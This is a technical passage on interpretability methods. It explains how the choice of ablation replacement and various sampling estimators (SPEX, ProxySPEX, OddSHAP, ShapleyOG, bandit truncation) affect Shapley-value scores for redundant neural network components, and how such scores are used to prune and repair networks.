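Even within one type of replacement, the details affect a component's score. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, study how the choice of counterfactual prompt affects the scores of attention heads. Each component has four possible runs. The network's performance in a run is *Y*(*r*, *c*), where *r* is 1 if the rest of the network runs on the original prompt and 0 if it runs on the counterfactual one, and *c* likewise indicates which prompt the component's output comes from.

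noising effect = *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(1, 0)

pure effect = *Y*(0, 1) − *Y*(0, 0)

interaction = *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(1, 0) − *Y*(0, 1) + *Y*(0, 0)

The pure effect is what denoising measures. Subtracting it from the noising effect leaves the interaction, so

noising effect = pure effect + interaction

The interaction is the second difference from the previous section, where the two players are the component and everything that bypasses it. In the first example, if the replacement value is 0 and B is the rest of the network, A has a pure effect of 1 and an interaction of −1, which add up to a noising effect of 0.

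Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues prove a limit on the size of this interaction. The noising and pure effects measure the same change in the component, but in two different states of the rest of the network. They differ only if the effect of the component's change depends on that state, and for a smooth function the second derivative measures this dependence. Averaging it over the region between the four runs gives

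|interaction| ≤ (change in the component) × (change in the rest) × (maximum curvature)

The interaction can be no larger than the product of three factors. The first two are the distances between the original and altered vectors, and the third is the largest second derivative of the performance measure, in any direction, within the region between those vectors. This limit grows as the replacement moves further from the original output, but a distant replacement doesn't guarantee a large interaction. If later layers respond linearly throughout the region, the interaction is zero at any distance.

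The function min(1, *a* + *b*) has a sharp corner, so the limit does not apply to it, but the condition for a zero interaction does. With a replacement value of 0.5, the sum *a* + *b* is 2, 1.5, 1.5 and 1 in the four runs, all on the flat part of the function, so the interaction is zero. With a replacement value of 0, the last sum is 0, which is below the corner, and the interaction is −1. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues gradually moved the outputs of six IOI heads from their original to their altered values, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

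When all the attention heads were ranked by noising effect and by pure effect, the correlation between the two rankings depended heavily on the prompts and the model.

| Task | What the altered prompt changes | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word, between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | Swaps the two names | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | One pronoun | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
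| Completing a date with a later year | The last two digits of the first year, to 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Uses unrelated names, none repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Uses unrelated names, none repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Completing a date with a later year | The last two digits of the first year, to 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two IOI results for GPT-2 small use the same performance measure, so the altered prompt accounts for the drop from 0.919 to 0.509. The other tasks mostly fit the explanation that altered prompts closer to the original give smaller interactions, but the gender task does not fit well, since its altered prompt also changes only one word.

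Better agreement between the rankings is a poor reason to prefer swapped names. Swapping the names still leaves one of them repeated, so heads that only detect the repetition behave much the same. Noising with swapped names puts none of the circuit's four induction heads in the top 26, while noising with unrelated names ranks one of them second. Prompts that keep interactions small also make redundant heads harder to detect.

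Compiled transformers have a similar drawback as test models. In 99 of the 129 compiled programs that Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues checked, the interaction was essentially zero for every component and every pair of inputs. A method may therefore work well on such models without being tested on the problem.

### Replacing many outputs at once

The choice matters more in joint ablations, where the mixture of replaced and intact outputs may be one that no prompt could produce.

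Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with geometry. Suppose a network's normal states, each described by two numbers, fill a disc of radius *r* centred at (0, 0). Combining the first number from (*r*, 0) with the second from (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is about 1.41*r* from the centre and so outside the disc, even though both numbers came from normal states. They prove that some combination falls outside for almost any shape other than a rectangular box aligned with the axes. With *n* numbers from *n* different points, the distance from the centre can reach √*n* times the radius. Real states don't form such simple shapes, but the example shows why taking each missing head's output from a different prompt can move a network further from its normal states as more heads go missing.

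Moving activations outside their normal range is not always harmful. Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if later layers ignore it, and "pernicious" if it activates pathways that are normally inactive. A pernicious departure can produce exactly the behaviour a researcher expected, but for a different reason. This distinction is hard to apply to redundancy, because a backup head that activates only when the name movers are missing is also a pathway the intact network hardly uses. The evidence for a genuine backup is stronger if the head responds when the name movers' output is replaced with their output on prompts without the relevant name. If the head responds only when their output is set to zero, the unusual input may be the cause.

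If all the replacement outputs come from one altered prompt, they are consistent with one another, though not with the intact heads. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues did this on the IOI task, using altered prompts with unrelated names. Ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 heads of the circuit lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact and subtract about 1.1 when it is ablated. A Shapley value averages over both situations, so the score of a head outside the circuit may average help in one with harm in the other.

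Tests of whole circuits show how much the choice of replacement can matter when most of the network is removed. Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside the IOI circuit and found that the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with slightly different methods. The percentage was lower when they replaced outputs with resampled ones instead of averages, and it rose with the number of prompts in the average. It was higher when they replaced signals on individual connections instead of the outputs of whole heads. Some combinations of choices put it above 100% or below zero.

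Li and Janson found an equally large effect when they searched for the best circuits of 1,000 connections on the same task. Loss under optimal replacement was 32% lower than with counterfactual prompts, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampled outputs. The choice of replacement also affected how the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand compared with the best ones. Under optimal replacement, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss than that circuit, while under the other methods even smaller circuits had 84–85% less.

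### Comparing replacements in practice

Few studies directly test how the choice of replacement affects scores from joint ablation. Aghilar and colleagues recalculated the unique, redundant and synergistic parts of their scores using two ways of drawing replacement values. The redundant parts typically changed by about 10% and the synergistic parts by about 5%. But they made this comparison only on small networks trained on artificial data, with inputs as the players. They scored the IOI heads using only mean replacement.

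Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues measured interactions between six pairs of early MLPs in GPT-2 small on the date task, replacing the MLPs' outputs first with means and then with resampled outputs. Each pair's interaction had the same sign under both methods. The two redundant pairs had redundancies of 0.22 and 0.13 logits with means, and 0.19 and 0.09 with resampling. This agreement is encouraging, but the test was mild because both replacements came from the same set of altered prompts. None of these studies recalculates Shapley values for attention heads under several replacements, so they leave open how much a ranking based on those values would change.

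It is sensible to settle the question before choosing the replacement. To test which heads can supply the name when the name movers lack that information, a researcher should use activations from prompts with unrelated names. If the question is which heads a compressed model can do without, the replacement should be zeros when the compressed model will have nothing in their place, or a constant when it can store one. The same replacement rule should apply to every coalition, because changing it partway would combine values from different games.

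The results should include scores from at least two replacements, with the total for each. Ranks or shares of the total are better to compare than raw values, because *v*(∅) differs between replacements and the Shapley values therefore sum to different amounts. Repeating the calculation with the same replacement on a new sample of prompts shows how much the ranks vary by chance. Rank changes between replacements that exceed this variation are findings in their own right.

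| Change between replacements | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A head ranks high under zero and low under the mean | It writes much the same thing on every prompt |
| A head ranks high under resampling and low under optimal replacement | Wrong information does more harm than missing information |
| An IOI head ranks high with unrelated names and low with swapped names | It detects that a name repeats, and not which name it is |
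| Two heads look redundant under zero and independent under resampling | Each can fill in for the other but can't cancel a false signal from it |

The second replacement doubles the number of runs, which is still manageable for a group as small as the eleven name movers and backups.

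## Estimating the scores with a limited number of model runs

Eleven heads form 2,048 coalitions, so a researcher can run them all and calculate every score exactly. Running every coalition of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small is impossible, so the researcher has to estimate the scores from a sample. Sampling methods differ in how many runs they need and in what they assume about the network. Several of these assumptions are least likely to hold for redundant components.

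### What each budget buys

An *evaluation* means running one coalition on a whole batch of prompts. Butler and colleagues report that one evaluation of Llama-3.1-8B on 120 exam questions took about 1.7 seconds on a single GPU. GPT-2 small would be faster because it is far smaller, but the proportions would be the same.

| What to run, for 144 heads | Evaluations | Time at 1.7 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
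| Every head ablated alone | 144 | 4 minutes |
| 8*n* log₂ *n* random coalitions | about 8,260 | 4 hours |
| Every pair of heads ablated together | 10,296 | 5 hours |
| 1,000 random orderings | about 144,000 | 3 days |
| Every coalition | about 2 × 10⁴³ | about 10³⁶ years |

Ablating every pair of heads measures each pair's interaction with the rest of the network intact. This interaction is zero when a third head can also perform the same function. A researcher who already knows the main heads can use far fewer model runs by ablating those first and then testing the others one by one.

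With 100 prompts in each evaluation, 1,000 orderings require the network to process 14.4 million prompts. Because Shapley values are additive, we can estimate their average over prompts without running every coalition on every prompt. For the same amount of computing, it is usually better to run many coalitions on a few fresh prompts each than a few coalitions on many prompts, as long as the two runs in each subtraction use the same prompts.

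### Sampling orderings

The simplest estimate follows the definition of the Shapley value. We draw a random ordering, restore the components one at a time, and record how much each one adds. A single ordering gives one marginal contribution for every component. The average over *m* orderings is an unbiased estimate, with

standard error = σ/√*m*

where σ is the standard deviation of the component's marginal contribution across orderings. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many orderings.

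In the three-head network, C always adds 1, so one ordering is enough to score it. A adds 2 in half of the orderings and nothing in the rest, so σ is 1, and 1,000 orderings estimate its value of 1 with a standard error of 0.03. If *k* copies share the 2-logit signal, each adds 2 in 1/*k* of the orderings, and the standard error as a fraction of the true value is √((*k* − 1)/*m*). With 1,000 orderings, that is 3% for two copies, 8% for eight and 14% for twenty. Redundant heads are therefore the hardest to score individually, but a single ordering gives their exact total of 2, because exactly one copy comes first in every ordering.

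To score a single head, one can average independent random marginal contributions of that head instead of going through whole orderings. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) considers this version for datasets. Each contribution takes two evaluations, so 1,000 of them take 2,000 evaluations, compared with 144,000 for whole orderings.

### Stopping early and sampling selectively

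Even sampling orderings takes too much computation for the thousands of filters in an image classifier. Ghorbani and Zou therefore combined two shortcuts in an algorithm that looks for the *k* filters with the highest Shapley values, without scoring the others precisely. They set *k* to 100.

1. Start with the intact network and remove filters in a random order, recording how much performance falls each time.
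2. Once performance is below a chosen threshold, treat the network as dead. Record zero for all remaining filters in that ordering without running them. This is *early truncation*.
3. After each ordering, update every sampled filter's average and a confidence interval around it.
4. In the next ordering, sample only the filters whose interval still contains the *k*th largest average. Stop when there are none left.

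Steps 3 and 4 make this a *multi-armed bandit* method, named after a gambler deciding which slot machines to keep playing. A filter that is clearly inside or clearly outside the top 100 needs no more samples. The intervals come from the empirical Bernstein bound, which in its usual form has a half-width of

*s*√(2 ln(3/δ)/*t*) + 3*R* ln(3/δ)/*t*

after *t* samples, where *s* is the standard deviation so far, *R* is the range of possible values and δ is the permitted chance of error. The second term matters for backups. A component that contributes only rarely may start with a long run of zeros, which makes *s* zero, but the second term keeps the interval wide until *t* is large.

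Ghorbani and Zou compared the bandit method with ordinary sampling on SqueezeNet, a network with 2,976 filters that they had trained to classify faces by gender. Ordinary sampling needed around 100,000 samples per filter, while the bandit method needed fewer than 10,000 for most filters. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.988. Truncation saved roughly another factor of ten. The number of evaluations falls somewhat less than the number of samples, because once most filters have dropped out of the sampling, the previous step in the ordering no longer provides one of the two evaluations needed for each comparison.

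Selective sampling has a drawback when copies dilute one another's scores. If twenty copies each score clearly below the boundary, the algorithm stops sampling them while their scores are still rough, even when the group as a whole matters more than any filter in the top 100.

### Why truncation can hide redundant components

A copy contributes only when all the other copies are missing, which mostly happens in the small coalitions that truncation skips. Among 144 heads, a head without copies joins 71.5 others on average, while the first of eight copies to be added back joins about 15, and the first of twenty joins about 6.

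Suppose the intact network scores 10 logits. A group of *k* copies supplies 2 of them, and many other components supply the remaining 8 in equal amounts. The algorithm treats the network as broken below 3 logits. While at least one copy is left, the score falls to 3 when an eighth of the other components remain, since 2 + 8/8 = 3. The algorithm records the group's 2 logits only if the last copy is removed before that point, which happens with probability about (7/8)ᵏ.

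| Copies | True group total | Recorded group total | Share lost by the copies | Share lost by other components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.75 | 13% | 31% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.53 | 23% | 27% |
| 4 | 2 | 1.17 | 41% | 21% |
| 8 | 2 | 0.69 | 66% | 16% |
| 20 | 2 | 0.14 | 93% | 13% |

Truncation lowers every score here, but when there are more than two copies, it lowers the copies' scores most. The close agreement on SqueezeNet doesn't rule this out, because a small redundant group among 2,976 filters would hardly affect a correlation.

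The size of the bias depends on the threshold. In this example, a threshold of 2 logits or less would not lower the copies' scores, because one copy alone keeps the network at the threshold. If no component does harm in the skipped coalitions, the total missing from all scores is at most the threshold minus *v*(∅). The estimated scores should sum to *v*(*N*) − *v*(∅), so any shortfall beyond sampling error comes from truncation. If the damaged network really is dead, the skipped contributions are zero and truncation adds no bias. The copies' low scores are then correct Shapley values, for the reason given earlier with the essential component D.

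### Fitting a straight line to random ablations

Another approach is to ablate random sets of components and fit a formula that predicts the result. The simplest formula gives each component one weight:

*v*(*S*) ≈ *b* + the sum of *w*ᵢ over the components *i* in *S*

Suppose each component is intact with probability one half, independently of the others. With enough runs, least squares sets *w*ᵢ to the average of *v* when *i* is intact minus its average when *i* is ablated. The other components vary the same way in both cases, so this difference is *i*'s Banzhaf value. Every run helps estimate every weight, whereas a step in a sampled ordering helps estimate only one component's score.

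Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, used this kind of regression on a very large scale, but with much lighter ablations. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), sets a small, fixed share of the components to zero in each run and fits separate weights for each example.

| Network | Components | Share ablated | Runs |
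|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (images) | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 (images) | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 |
| Vision transformer | 82,944 | 5% | 200,000 |
| GPT-2 (short stories) | 64,512 | 2.5% | 200,000 |

Shah and colleagues then tested whether the weights predicted the effect of new random ablations. For ResNet-50 with 5% of the filters ablated, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.65, compared with 0.34 when they predicted the results by adding up single-ablation effects. For GPT-2, the correlation was 0.85 when they ablated the same share of components as in the runs used to fit the weights. Fitting with a fifth as many runs lowered the correlation for ResNet-18 only from 0.70 to 0.65.

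But weights can predict light ablations well and still miss redundancy. If *k* components carry copies of the same 2-logit signal and each run ablates a small share α of all components, the other *k* − 1 copies are all missing with probability about αᵏ⁻¹, so each copy gets a weight of about 2αᵏ⁻¹.

| Copies | 2.5% ablated | 10% ablated | 50% ablated (Banzhaf) | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
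| 2 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

When each run ablates 2.5% of the components, the weights are close to single-ablation effects. In 200,000 runs, a given set of three copies would be ablated together only about three times. Ablating more components per run reveals the redundancy but moves the network further from its normal operation.

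Ablating the same number of components every time causes a smaller problem. Changing *b* can then exactly offset a constant added to every weight, so the data determine the differences between weights but not their level. This does not affect rankings, but a weight of zero need not mean that a component has no effect. Varying the number of ablated components removes the ambiguity.

### Fourier coefficients

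A straight line can't represent interactions, and adding a term for every pair and triple soon requires more terms than runs. Two related methods, SPEX and ProxySPEX, search for the few terms that matter. Both use the *Fourier coefficients* of *v*, one for each set *T* of components:

*F*(*T*) = the average of (−1)^|*S* ∩ *T*| × *v*(*S*) over all coalitions *S*

The sign is positive if an even number of *T*'s members are intact and negative if an odd number are. In the three-head network, *F* is 2 for the empty set, which is the average of *v*. It is −0.5 for {A}, {B}, {C} and {A, B}, and 0 for all other sets. Adding all the coefficients, with signs given by the same rule, recovers *v*(*S*). For the empty coalition every sign is positive, so the sum is 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 0.

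All the earlier scores follow from these coefficients.

| Score | Formula | In the three-head network |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf value of *i* | −2*F*({*i*}) | 1 for A |
| Shapley value of *i* | −2 × sum of *F*(*T*)/\|*T*\| over odd-sized sets *T* containing *i* | 1 for A |
| Banzhaf interaction of *T* | (−2)^\|*T*\| × *F*(*T*) | −2 for A and B |
| Harsanyi dividend of *T* | (−2)^\|*T*\| × sum of *F*(*S*) over all *S* containing *T* | −2 for A and B |
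| OR term of *T* | −(−2)^\|*T*\| × sum of (−1)^\|*S*\| *F*(*S*) over all *S* containing *T* | 2 for A and B |

The conversion table in the ProxySPEX paper gives the Banzhaf interaction as −2*F*(*T*), which is correct only for single components. For the pair A and B, it would give +1, wrongly indicating synergy instead of redundancy. The formula above is from *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025).

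Kang and colleagues search for Fourier coefficients rather than dividends because a Fourier coefficient is an average over runs, so small errors in *v* stay small instead of accumulating as they do in a dividend.

### SPEX: designed masks

A *mask* lists the components left intact in a run. SPEX chooses masks so that tens of thousands of runs can show which of the 2ⁿ coefficients are large.

1. Build a structured set of 256 masks and transform their results. This gives 256 sums, each of which adds together many Fourier coefficients. If few coefficients are large, many sums contain just one large coefficient.
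2. Repeat the runs with a fixed pattern of components switched in every mask. Each switch keeps or reverses a coefficient's sign depending on which components are in its set. After enough switches, the sequence of signs identifies the set.
3. Read the set from the signs using an error-correcting code, the technique that recovers a message from a noisy radio signal. Noise and small coefficients may have flipped some of the signs.
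4. Subtract the identified coefficient from the other sums that contain it. This may leave another large coefficient on its own, so repeat until no more appear.

Kang and colleagues use three such sets of masks, with about 5 log₂ *n* switches each, where 5 is roughly the size of the largest set the method can identify. The total is 3 × 256 × 5 log₂ *n* evaluations, or about 27,500 for 144 heads. They warn that SPEX can fail if the coefficients are not sparse, that is, if more than a few are large.

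### ProxySPEX: random masks and trees

Butler and colleagues replaced SPEX's designed masks with a model that learns from random masks. Their method needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX to make equally accurate predictions.

1. Draw between 2*n* log₂ *n* and 8*n* log₂ *n* masks, with every coalition equally likely. For 144 heads, this means about 2,060 to 8,260.
2. Run the network on each mask and record *v*.
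3. Fit *gradient boosted trees*. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about which components are intact, and each new tree corrects errors left by the previous ones.
4. Convert the trees to Fourier coefficients. This conversion is exact and needs no further runs of the network. At each question about a component *i*, the average of the two branches supplies the coefficients without *i*, and half their difference supplies those with *i*.
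5. Keep the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough in tests on film reviews and image captions. If it improves predictions on held-out runs, refit their sizes by regression.
6. Convert the coefficients to Shapley values, interaction indices or OR terms.

The number of masks follows a rule of thumb from sparse signal recovery theory and isn't guaranteed to be enough. Butler and colleagues used 5,000 masks for 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which is close to 8*n* log₂ *n*. The runs took about two and a half hours.

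Besides sparsity, ProxySPEX assumes *hierarchy*, meaning that a set with a large coefficient usually has subsets with large coefficients too. Trees build up a large interaction one component at a time, so they need its smaller subsets to have detectable effects. Butler and colleagues checked this assumption on 20 examples each from the film-review and image-caption tasks. They took the sets with the largest coefficients and removed one member at a time from each. Over 80% of the resulting subsets were also among the sets with the largest coefficients. The trees did poorly on artificial functions that the researchers constructed from ten random sets of five inputs, with no smaller terms. The evidence for hierarchy comes from words and image patches, so it may not carry over to heads.

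### When redundancy breaks the assumptions

For *k* perfect copies of a 2-logit signal, every non-empty set of copies has the same Fourier coefficient, −2/2ᵏ. A purely redundant group therefore satisfies hierarchy completely, but it violates sparsity as the number of copies grows.

| Copies | Non-zero coefficients | Size of each | Runs with every copy missing, out of 8,260 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 2,065 |
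| 4 | 15 | 0.125 | 516 |
| 8 | 255 | 0.008 | 32 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 0.000002 | fewer than 1 |

If *v* otherwise varies by about 1 logit between random masks, the sampling error of a coefficient after 8,260 runs is about 1/√8,260, or 0.011. The coefficients for pairs and groups of four are well above this error, while those for groups of eight are below it. A list of 200 coefficients would also have to leave out at least 55 of the 255 for a group of eight, although all 255 are equally important.

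Trees can describe an OR more compactly than Fourier coefficients can. A single tree can test whether each copy is intact in turn, needing only *k* tests for *k* copies. But a useful first test is hard to find when fitting the tree, because with eight copies each one changes the average output by only 0.016 logits. Trees limited to a depth of three, one of the settings Butler and colleagues tried, can't represent any interaction among more than three components.

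This failure is easy to overlook because ProxySPEX is usually judged by *R*², the share of the variation in *v* that it predicts on new random masks. These masks almost never remove all eight copies, so a fitted model that omits their effect would lose only about 1.5 percentage points of *R*² in this example. A high *R*² therefore shows that large redundant groups rarely matter under half-ablation, but it doesn't rule them out.

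If the masks are drawn so that every coalition size is equally likely, as in the Shapley value, all *k* copies are missing in one run out of *k* + 1 on average. For eight copies, that is one run in nine, compared with one in 256 when each copy is removed independently with probability 1/2.

### Estimators published in 2026

Several recent methods estimate Shapley values by fitting a model to sampled coalitions and calculating the model's own Shapley values. Many of them use *paired sampling*, which runs each coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the components it leaves out. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why this works. Any *v* splits into an odd part and an even part:

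odd part = [*v*(*S*) − *v*(complement of *S*)]/2

even part = [*v*(*S*) + *v*(complement of *S*)]/2

Shapley values depend only on the odd part of the scoring function, which changes sign when the kept and removed components are swapped. The even part stays the same under that swap. Paired sampling runs the model on each subset of components and on its complement, which lets a regression fit the two parts separately, so the even part no longer disturbs the estimate.

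If the only players are two redundant heads, A and B, that share a 2-logit signal, the odd part is −1 with neither intact, 0 with one and +1 with both. Two independent heads that each add 1 logit have the same odd part. The Shapley values are therefore easy to estimate, but everything that identifies A and B as substitutes is in the even part. A researcher who wants interactions can fit the even part using data from the same runs.

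OddSHAP, a method by Fumagalli and colleagues, uses ProxySPEX to select promising odd-sized interactions, then estimates them and the single components together by regression. It was tested with about 100 runs per player; at that rate, 144 heads would need about 14,400 runs. On the largest problem, a model of crime rates with 101 inputs, OddSHAP's mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 2.7 for sampled orderings and 5.3 for trees alone. Estimates from trees alone can stay wrong however many runs are added, because trees may not be able to fit *v*. OddSHAP's regression step avoids this problem, and its estimates approach the true values as the sample approaches all coalitions.

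In the same tests, a method that sets all interactions among five or more inputs to zero was very accurate on most tree-based models, but was among the less accurate methods on a language model and an image model. These interactions therefore seem to matter more in neural networks, and a big redundant group would add to them, so ignoring them could make the scores less accurate.

Of the methods so far, only the bandit algorithm uses early results to decide what to run next, and it chooses components rather than coalitions. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) uses early results to choose coalitions. It begins with the empty network, the full network, each component alone, and the full network with only that component ablated, which makes 290 runs for 144 heads. It then fits a Gaussian process, which predicts *v* for every untested coalition and estimates the uncertainty of each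 prediction. The Gaussian process assumes that coalitions have similar values if they differ in few components, and it learns how much each component matters to that similarity. *ShapleyOG* next runs the pair of complementary coalitions expected to most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values.

Averaged over 14 problems, ShapleyOG had the lowest error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 model runs, and it matched OddSHAP's accuracy with up to about half as many runs. Besides the runs themselves, its calculations take under a minute for 1,024 runs and about 15 minutes for 8,192 on the larger problems. It is therefore worth using when one run takes 0.1 seconds or more, while OddSHAP is quicker when a run takes 0.01 seconds. An earlier version, ShaplEIG, was about as accurate but took up to 23 hours for 2,048 runs. Methods with a fixed sampling plan did better on a few small problems, and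 Rundel and colleagues do not know why. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) also adapts its sampling, using a pilot sample to learn how to draw the remaining coalitions.

The starting runs of ShapleyOG suit simple redundancy well, because a redundant copy has a large effect when it is the only component present and no effect when it is the only one ablated. They are less informative about late heads that depend on earlier ones, because these late heads may show no effect in either kind of run. The tests of OddSHAP and ShapleyOG used inputs as players, so the accuracy of both methods on attention heads with known backups is still unknown.

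| Method | Evaluations for 144 heads | Main assumption | Likely failure under redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs ablated | 10,296 | Two removals are enough to expose a backup | Misses groups of three or more substitutes |
| Sampled orderings | About 144,000 for 1,000 orderings | None about the network | Individual copies' scores are noisy, though their total is not |
| Truncated bandit | Varies; saves most when few components are near the boundary | A badly damaged network has nothing left to measure | Skips the small coalitions where copies contribute, and stops sampling diluted copies |
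| Regression on light ablations (COAR) | No fixed rule; 2 to 22 per component in the tests above | Effects roughly add up | Copies score almost as low as under single ablation |
| SPEX | About 27,500 | Few large Fourier coefficients, in sets of up to about five | A large group spreads over too many small coefficients |
| ProxySPEX | About 2,060 to 8,260 | Sparsity and hierarchy | Same as SPEX, while *R*² can stay high |
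| OddSHAP | About 14,400 at 100 per head | Few large odd-sized interactions, for accuracy at small budgets | Scores heads without showing which ones are substitutes |
| ShapleyOG | Tested with 256 to 8,192 | Similar coalitions have similar values | May miss copies that work only when other components are intact |

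## Using the scores to prune and repair networks

Researchers mostly use these scores to decide what to remove. Pruning removes components with low scores to make a network smaller, and repair removes components with negative scores to improve its performance. Many studies also remove the highest-scoring components to check that performance collapses. Some authors credit their results to joint ablations accounting for interactions, but few compare their scores with the effects of ablating the same components one at a time.

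### From brain lesions to language models

Neuroscientists who study brain damage face the same problem with redundancy. In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) introduced *multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis* (MSA), which estimates the contributions of a system's parts, and their interactions, from experiments that disable several parts at once. They tried it on a model of a nervous system and on data from experiments that temporarily switch parts off.

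Researchers can run any coalition in an artificial network, but with living brains they often can't choose the coalitions. *Game theoretical mapping of white matter contributions to visuospatial attention* (2020) treats 11 bundles of nerve fibres and the rest of the brain as the players, and each patient's coalition is the set of players their stroke left uninjured. Twelve players have 4,096 possible coalitions, so the researchers used a version of MSA that estimates the Shapley values from incomplete data.

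Dixit and colleagues extended MSA to outputs that consist of many numbers. They apply the usual Shapley formula to each number separately, so a component of an image generator gets a map of what it adds to every pixel. They call this map a *Shapley Mode*.

Researchers applied the method to a face generator with 1,987 filters, ablating filters by setting their outputs to zero. They grouped filters with similar maps and removed whole groups. Without the group responsible for teeth, the network drew closed-lip smiles. Without the groups for both eyes and teeth, it left a strange dark shape around the eyes. Whether the teeth filters count as replaceable depends on the value function. Removing them would barely change a measure of how realistic the face looks, but it would greatly change a measure of the pixels around the mouth.

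The same team scored the 200 hidden neurons of small networks that classify handwritten digits, with accuracy as *v* and zero as the replacement value. Removing the 40 highest-scoring neurons reduced accuracy to chance in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, but only to 50% in networks trained without one. Dixit and colleagues conclude that networks trained without the penalty rely on more neurons and are more robust. This doesn't necessarily mean the neurons are redundant, because accuracy would also fall only part of the way if every neuron made a small contribution that no other neuron could replace.

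For the 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B, *v* was performance at arithmetic, identifying languages and recalling capital cities. In one early layer, removing a single expert lowered average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, while removing the other seven had little effect. The seven can't be adequate backups for the important expert, because accuracy fell when it was removed even though all of them were intact. Dixit and colleagues read the result as a sign of redundant experts, but the seven may just do little on these tasks.

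Dixit and colleagues then used the arithmetic scores to choose which experts to remove before testing the model on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems on which the intact model scores about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts lowered accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing one high-scoring expert. Removing the top 40 lowered it to zero. The ranking therefore carries over from plain sums to word problems. The 70 may matter so little because they are irrelevant to maths or because the other 186 compensate for their removal, and the ranking can't distinguish between these explanations. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy can't be detected from individual contributions alone, and they leave interactions between pairs for later work. Calculating the scores from 1,000 orderings took just under nine days on one GPU.

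### Removing the most important filters

*Neuron Shapley* (2020) reports the best-known result of this kind. Ghorbani and Zou scored the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3 by their contribution to overall accuracy, then removed the highest-scoring filters.

| Filters removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Top 10 | 38% |
| Top 20 | 8% |
| 20 at random | Unchanged |

Removing the top 30 filters reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing. When filters were ranked by *neuron conductance*, a score based on gradients, it took about twice as many.

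These results show that the method finds filters the network can't do without, but they don't show which filters are redundant. If anything, they suggest that the remaining filters can't take over from the top 20, since accuracy collapsed without them. The top 20 might still include some filters along with their own backups, but the joint drop doesn't show whether they do. A 36-point drop from removing ten filters could come from filters that each lower accuracy by 3.6 points when removed alone, which single ablation would also find, or from filters that have no effect when removed alone.

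Ghorbani and Zou did compare their scores with single ablation, which they call leave-one-out, but for a narrower task. They took four image classes (carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell) and used the share of each class's images that the network recognised as *v*. To find filters specific to a class, they first set aside the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. Removing the top 40 of the remaining filters made the network much worse at recognising the class and left its overall accuracy intact. The Shapley ranking did more damage to the class than rankings by single-ablation effect, by the size of a filter's weights or by the strength of its response. Ghorbani and Zou show this comparison in charts without giving the size of the advantage over single ablation. They do give figures for conductance on the carousel class:

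| Class-specific filters removed | Accuracy on carousels, Shapley ranking | Accuracy on carousels, conductance ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 20% | 64% |
| Top 20 | 8% | 40% |

The advantage over single ablation could come from redundancy among some of these filters, or just from less noise in the Shapley scores, which average many measurements of each filter. Comparing the loss from removing the filters jointly to the sum of the losses from removing each one alone would help to distinguish these explanations.

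Later papers have applied the algorithm to new problems, but these applications don't test whether the Inception-v3 results hold up. For example, *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses it to find the most important neurons in a network that learns one task after another.

### Removing components that do harm

Ghorbani and Zou also tried to repair their face classifier, a SqueezeNet trained on celebrity photographs, which did badly on Black women. They scored each filter by its contribution to accuracy on a benchmark with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and removed the filters with the most negative scores. Accuracy on Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%, and the benchmark average from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on the celebrity photographs fell only slightly. Choosing filters by conductance instead raised the benchmark average to 88.7%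 and required removing 105 filters, many more than with the Shapley method. They computed the scores and measured the improvement on the same benchmark, so part of the gain may be specific to its faces.

A second repair defended Inception-v3 against attacks that change an image imperceptibly to make the network misclassify it. Here *v* was the attacker's success rate minus accuracy on unaltered images, so a high score marked a filter that helped the attacker. Removing the 16 highest-scoring filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 74% to 67%. When filters were chosen by conductance instead, the same protection required removing 20 and lowered accuracy to 53.2%. Ghorbani and Zou caution that a new attack designed for the repaired network would still work. Attacks designed on other networks, however, succeeded 37% less often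 on average.

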